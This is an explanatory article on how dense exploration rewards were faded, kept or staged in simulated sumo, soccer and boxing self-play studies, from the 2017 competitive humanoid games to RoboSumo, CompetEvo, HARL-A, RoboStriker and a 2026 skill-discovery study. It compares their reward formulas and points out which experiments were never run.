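Bansal and colleagues don't give the iteration at which any of these behaviours first appeared, and there seems to be no published timeline elsewhere. Quartz reports that the researchers said it was difficult to track exactly how the agents learned, because it happened slowly over thousands of iterations.

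"Late in training" therefore means only that the trained agents showed these behaviours. A charge or a feint could have first appeared while the agents were still earning some exploration reward. In the earlier sumo example, attacking becomes worthwhile for an evenly matched agent shortly before the annealing ends, and the agent could have started learning to attack even earlier through lucky accidents. Because the annealing was gradual, there is no single moment before and after which to compare behaviour, although Quartz describes the reward in the soccer-like game as having "switched" once the agents could walk.

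The logic of the games suggests a rough order in which the behaviours emerged. An agent has to be able to stand before it can charge effectively, and charging presumably came before stepping aside at the edge, which wins only against an opponent that charges. Similarly, a feint is useless against a defender that ignores the kicker, and a defender has little reason to watch a kicker that can't yet shoot. The paper's one hint of such an order comes from You Shall Not Pass, where the blocker learned to raise its hand and the other humanoid "eventually learned to duck".

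Some of these behaviours may have come and gone. During very long training runs, Bansal and colleagues saw win rates fluctuate as agents adapted to each other's changing strategies. If a charging agent learns to stop short of the edge, the dodge no longer wins games, and its opponent may stop dodging. A video recorded 500 iterations earlier or later could show a different style of fighting.

Researchers can in principle record the order in which behaviours appear during training. The 2019 study of simulated soccer, *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, reports that its agents progressed from random movement to simple ball chasing and then to signs of cooperation. Training must have left similar evidence for the sumo and kick-and-defend agents, because their opponents were saved older versions, but OpenAI released only the finished policies.

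Establishing when these behaviours appear would require training new agents, saving a copy about every 50 iterations, and counting charges, dodges and feints in games against a fixed set of opponents. The same counts would also be needed for agents that keep the dense exploration reward throughout training. If the annealed agents dodged only after iteration 500, the exploration reward might have been suppressing dodges, or dodging might take that long to learn. If the agents that kept the reward still weren't dodging thousands of iterations later, the reward would be the more likely explanation.

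## Later sumo and fighting studies: dense rewards kept, staged or annealed

Other teams have trained simulated bodies to wrestle and box, and each had to get untrained agents to the point where they could win. Some used the 2017 method of gradually reducing the dense reward to zero. Others kept it throughout training, or taught basic skills in separate tasks before the agents began to fight.

### Rewarding contact in RoboSumo

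*Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* introduced the RoboSumo games to test how quickly agents adapt to a changing opponent. The RoboSumo games date from the same year as the original games and are now mainly of historical interest. Trapit Bansal, Ilya Sutskever and Igor Mordatch worked on both projects.

The fighters are an ant, a bug and a spider, with four, six and eight legs and two motors per leg. At equal masses, the ant beat the spider in about 84 per cent of games. The researchers made the weaker bodies heavier, nearly quadrupling the spider's mass, until all three were about evenly matched.

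In RoboSumo, an agent gains 2000 points for a win, loses 2000 for a loss and loses 1000 for a draw. The 2017 sumo games penalised a draw as heavily as a loss. Ignoring discounting and dense rewards, a RoboSumo agent that can always secure a draw should attack only if its chance of winning is above 25 per cent, whereas in the 2017 games any chance of winning was enough to justify attacking.

At every step, the agent also earns points for moving towards its opponent and for the force it exerts on the opponent's torso, and it loses points while the opponent is near the centre. The main text also lists a reward for staying near the centre, but the appendix omits it and adds a penalty for motor effort. Neither gives the weights of these rewards and penalties.

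RoboSumo's force term grows with the square of the force, and ramming an opponent raises the attacker's dense reward. Ramming lowered the 2017 agents' dense reward because their reward included a penalty for impact.

The penalty for the opponent's position is proportional to e⁻ᵈ, where d is the opponent's distance from the centre. Compared with its maximum at the centre, the penalty is 63 per cent smaller at 1 unit and 95 per cent smaller at 3 units, so most of the gain comes from moving the opponent the first unit.

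These terms give agents less incentive to stand around than the 2017 humanoids had, because neither list includes a standing bonus and an agent that waits while its opponent holds the middle loses points at every step. But the force term may be exploitable, since two ants could lean on each other and both collect it until time runs out, without either going over the edge. Whether this would be a good strategy depends on the reward weights.

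The team added the dense reward to speed up early training, but the paper describes no schedule for removing it, and the agents could still learn from it at test time. The team had good reason to keep it, because an agent had to adapt to a new opponent from as few as three episodes per round. The final results of three episodes contain little information, but a dense reward at each step can supply 1,500 rewards over three episodes of 500 steps. The researchers thought their method was unlikely to work with sparse rewards.

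The agents learned to win with the dense reward on. Against an ant that kept improving, ants using the team's adaptation method won 44 per cent of the last 25 of 100 rounds, compared with 30 per cent for ants that simply continued PPO training. Both groups had the dense reward, so the difference can't show whether keeping it helped or hurt.

RoboSumo doesn't require a permanent dense reward, since the 2019 study *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning* faded it in the same games.

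### A permanent reward that an idle ant can't collect

The ant sumo game in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also keeps its dense reward, but an ant that stands still gets none of it. Rho, Kim and colleagues use competition to produce skills that a person can operate with a few buttons. One policy picks one of five skills every ten time steps, and another turns that skill into motor commands. After training, a person picks the skills instead.

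Two ants fight in a square arena 8 metres across. An ant loses if it leaves the arena or falls. The winner gets 20 points, the loser gets −20, and a draw after ten seconds costs each ant 3. At every step, an ant also receives

2(d − d′) + 2(w − w′),

where d is the distance between the ants and w is the opponent's distance from the nearest edge, with d′ and w′ the same distances one step later. The weights stay at 2 for all 70,000 training iterations. The motor policy gets a further small reward, also permanent, for making the five skills easy to tell apart.

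(The reward table also names terms for staying alive, escaping, posture and effort. A fencing game in the same study has the same reward apart from the push term, and its table includes none of these, so the researchers had probably switched them off.)

An ant that walks from 4 metres to 1 metre away earns 6 points in total. It earns nothing more if it then stands still, and it loses the 6 points if it walks back. Pushing an opponent from the middle to the edge earns up to 8 points. By contrast, the 2017 humanoid standing 1 unit from the centre collected 4 points at every step until the game ended.

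This is close to the potential-based form that leaves the best policy unchanged. With a potential of −2(d + w) and the study's discount factor of 0.99, potential-based shaping would pay

2(d + w) − 0.99 × 2(d′ + w′).

The actual reward is lower by 0.02 points per step for each metre between the ants and each metre between the opponent and the edge. It also leaves a remainder at the end of the game, because the potential isn't zero then. Both differences favour an ant that closes in and pushes, so they are unlikely to make it passive.

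The permanent reward for approaching and pushing may even be useful. A draw comes after ten seconds, or 600 steps, so discounting reduces its 3-point penalty to less than a hundredth of a point at the start of the game. If only the result counted, an ant with less than an even chance of winning would therefore do better to avoid the fight. The permanent reward gives it a small reason to engage.

Rho and colleagues tested the final sumo policy against its own earlier versions, playing 1,000 games per pairing in each of three training runs. It usually beat the early versions, and draws became more common against recent ones. The increase in draws could mean the ants were evenly matched or had become cautious. Four people played five games each against the final ant and won two of the 20. Permanent dense rewards evidently didn't prevent competent play, but the study includes no run without the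 approach and push terms, so their effect is unknown.

The same study has a boxing game for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, simulated with 23 motorized joints. Here the dense reward is much larger. Each boxer starts with 100,000 hit points, and a punch drains them according to the square of its speed. At each step, a boxer receives 125 times the share of hit points it takes from its opponent, minus 125 times the share it loses. A punch to the torso at 10 metres per second drains 15 per cent and earns almost 19 points. Draining all of the opponent's hit points earns 125 points, more than four times the 30 for winning.

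This contact reward is zero-sum, and two boxers who stand still get nothing from it. A few other terms reward peaceful behaviour. For example, facing the opponent squarely earns up to 0.06 points per step, or about 6 points over a full 15-second round when discounted to the start. This gives the boxers a slight incentive not to fight, but a single good punch outweighs it.

The final boxing policy won more than 80 per cent of its games against every earlier version, so a humanoid could improve steadily with a large dense reward that never faded. However, the rule on falls could encourage a boxer to fall deliberately when it is about to lose, because a fall voids the round with a penalty of 3 points, while the penalty for a defeat is 30.

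### Fading over half of training, or all of it

*CompetEvo* (2024) follows the 2017 method most closely. Its agents change shape while they learn to fight. They start as RoboSumo's ant, bug or spider, and five adjustable numbers describe each leg, including the length and thickness of its segments. The four-legged ant therefore has 20 of these numbers and the eight-legged spider has 40. Thicker limbs can exert more force.

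Training begins with about 100 epochs (called iterations above) of practice at moving quickly in the right direction with little effort. The agents then fight under the 2017 mixing rule, with the falling weight on the dense reward called κ instead of α. In sumo, agents earn dense reward for pushing the opponent outwards, staying near the centre and moving towards the opponent. As in RoboSumo, a win earns 2000 points, a loss −2000 and a draw −1000 for each agent. In Run to Goal, agents earn dense reward for moving towards the goal, and the result is worth plus or minus 1000.

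In both games κ reaches zero at epoch 1000. Sumo training lasted 2000 epochs, so the agents were rewarded only for the result during the second half. Run to Goal training stopped at epoch 1000, so its agents never trained on the result alone. This probably made little difference, because κ was already below 0.1 in the last tenth of the run and winning that game mostly requires moving towards the goal.

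At 50,000 samples per epoch, the fading took 50 million samples, about a quarter of what Bansal and colleagues used for sumo in 2017. As a share of training, however, it was several times longer than the 10 to 15 per cent they report. It isn't clear whether the number of samples or the share of training is what matters for learning.

CompetEvo reports that the fading generally ends either halfway through training or at the end. It doesn't compare the two choices within one game, and it includes no agents that keep the dense reward. Its experiments compare bodies that can change shape with bodies that can't. Over 100 games in each pairing, the adaptable ants, bugs and spiders did better than the originals in both sumo and Run to Goal. The same annealing rule applied to all of them, so this result concerns body design.

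The researchers warn that without the warm-up, spiders in Run to Goal could learn to jump over their opponents and avoid physical confrontation. They considered this undesirable and used the warm-up to teach agents to move forward close to the ground. But jumping over an opponent is a good way to reach the goal first, so the reward for winning would have encouraged it. If the warm-up did prevent jumping, an early reward influenced how the agents moved long after it had stopped, and annealing can't rule out that kind of lasting effect. The paper doesn't report how often spiders jumped with and without the warm-up.

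### Teaching skills in separate tasks

*A Framework for Scalable Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in IsaacLab* (Peterson, Allred and colleagues, 2025) presents HARL-A, a training system with sumo games between teams of simulated robots, including the four-legged ANYmal C and the wheeled rover Leatherback. The researchers divided the training into three tasks instead of fading a reward.

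An ANYmal first learns to walk to a point. It earns dense reward for stable walking and for being close to the target, plus a bonus for getting there. Next it has to push a block out of the ring. At each step of this task it receives

tanh(r) + 1 − tanh(d),

multiplied by the length of the time step. Here r is the block's distance from the centre and d is the robot's distance from the block, both as fractions of the ring's radius. With the block at the centre and the robot right beside it, the formula gives about 1. With the block at the edge, it gives about 1.76.

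A robot could keep collecting that 1.76 by holding the block just inside the edge, much as a 2017 sumo agent could keep collecting its standing bonus. The researchers subtract a fixed penalty at every step to encourage faster pushing, and add a bonus when the block leaves the ring. If the penalty is larger than the dense reward, each step spent stalling lowers the robot's total reward, but the paper doesn't give the penalty's size.

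In the final task, an opposing team replaces the block, and the reward depends only on the result. A team gains a fixed amount when an opposing robot leaves the ring and loses the same amount when one of its own does. Under the formula, both teams also lose that amount if time runs out, but the accompanying text describes timeouts as earning no reward. If timeouts earn no reward, evenly matched teams lose nothing by avoiding each other, whereas under the formula they do better on average by fighting.

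Staging and fading the dense reward both end with agents that train only on results. When the reward fades, the agents play the real game from the start, and for a while an attack can lose them more dense reward than it gains them in results. In HARL-A, the robot first trains on a different task, pushing a block, where it has no opponent to attack or make a truce with. The dense reward ends before it meets one.

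The disadvantage is an abrupt switch. The rewards the robot learned to expect from pushing a block no longer apply, and if the first fights disrupt its walking, no reward helps to preserve it. A gradual change gives the agent time to adjust. Staging also requires the designer to know more about the game, because they have to guess which skills the fight will need. Pushing an object out of a ring is already close to a winning tactic in sumo.

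The earlier tasks make it harder to attribute the later tactics to competition alone. Peterson and colleagues saw ANYmals drag rovers out of the ring and rovers pull an ANYmal's leg out from under it. Dragging may come partly from the practice with the block, but the leg attack has no obvious counterpart in the earlier tasks.

Changing tasks also creates a practical difficulty, because a network needs the same number of inputs throughout but a walking robot has no opponent to observe. The researchers filled the unused inputs with zeros and later replaced the zeros with real measurements. They compared training with and without 50 padding zeros and found that the padding slowed learning at first. They did not compare training with and without the stages.

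Their main measure was the win rate of trained teams against the same teams' initial versions, with 1,000 simulated games at each point. It generally rose, except when trained rovers faced untrained ANYmals. This shows that the robots learned, but not that they needed the earlier tasks. The code is public, so other researchers could test this by giving a team the same total amount of training on the final task alone.

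HARL-A treats soccer in a similar way. A single robot first learns to approach the ball and drive it forward, with dense rewards for distance and a bonus for goals. It then plays a match in which it is rewarded for scoring and penalized for conceding or leaving the pitch. The 2017 kicker had to learn the same skills with a defender already in front of the goal.

*RoboStriker* uses stages for humanoid boxing, and its researchers did test one of them. They recorded professional boxers, added mirror images to bring the data to about 30 minutes of motion, and trained a simulated G1 to imitate the movements. They then compressed these movements into a small set of controls for a second policy. In the warm-up, this policy learned to hit a stationary opponent while a separate network rewarded it for moving like the recorded boxers, and in the final stage it trained through self-play.

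Imitation thus serves the same purpose as the standing bonus did in 2017, but it teaches far more than standing because the recordings include punches, defence and footwork. The version without the warm-up still landed almost no hits. Assuming that version kept the imitated movements, the boxers needed both punching skills and practice at hitting somebody before they could learn from each other.

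### Which studies test the 2017 finding

One could test the 2017 finding by training two groups of agents on the same game, keeping the dense reward for one and fading it out for the other. The table compares the sumo and boxing games on this point.

| Game | Win / loss / draw | Dense reward during training | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 sumo | +1000 / −1000 / −1000 | Faded, over about 10–15% of training | Dense reward kept |
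| RoboSumo, in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* | +2000 / −2000 / −1000 | Kept, and available in testing | No alternative |
| Sumo in *CompetEvo* | +2000 / −2000 / −1000 | Faded, over half of training | No alternative |
| Team sumo, Peterson and colleagues | Equal gain and loss; timeout unclear | Only in the earlier tasks | No alternative |
| Ant sumo, Rho and colleagues | +20 / −20 / −3 | Kept | No alternative |
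| G1 boxing, Rho and colleagues | +30 / −30 / −5 | Kept | No alternative |

Among the later games in the table, only CompetEvo's uses the 2017 method, and the paper doesn't test that choice. The RoboSumo team, Peterson and colleagues, and Rho and colleagues chose other solutions and didn't compare them with annealing. The warm-up experiment in *RoboStriker* covers only the preparation before self-play.

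The results can't be compared directly across the rows because the games differ in their bodies, rules, discounting and dense rewards, and most of the researchers measured success against opponents from their own project.

The permanent rewards in the 2026 games weaken one possible reading of the 2017 result, that agents become passive whenever a dense reward stays on. The G1 boxers kept improving with a dense reward larger than the reward for winning. The always-dense sumo agents may have become passive because they were rewarded for standing near the centre, whatever their opponent did.

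RoboSumo would suit a test of this, since researchers have already used it with both permanent and fading rewards. They could train one group of ants with the approach and contact rewards and another with the 2017 reward for standing near the centre, keeping the reward in some runs of each group and fading it in others. If only the ants with a permanent standing reward stopped fighting, the choice of dense reward would matter more than whether it faded. If both permanent rewards produced weaker fighters, the case for annealing would extend beyond the reward that Bansal and colleagues used.
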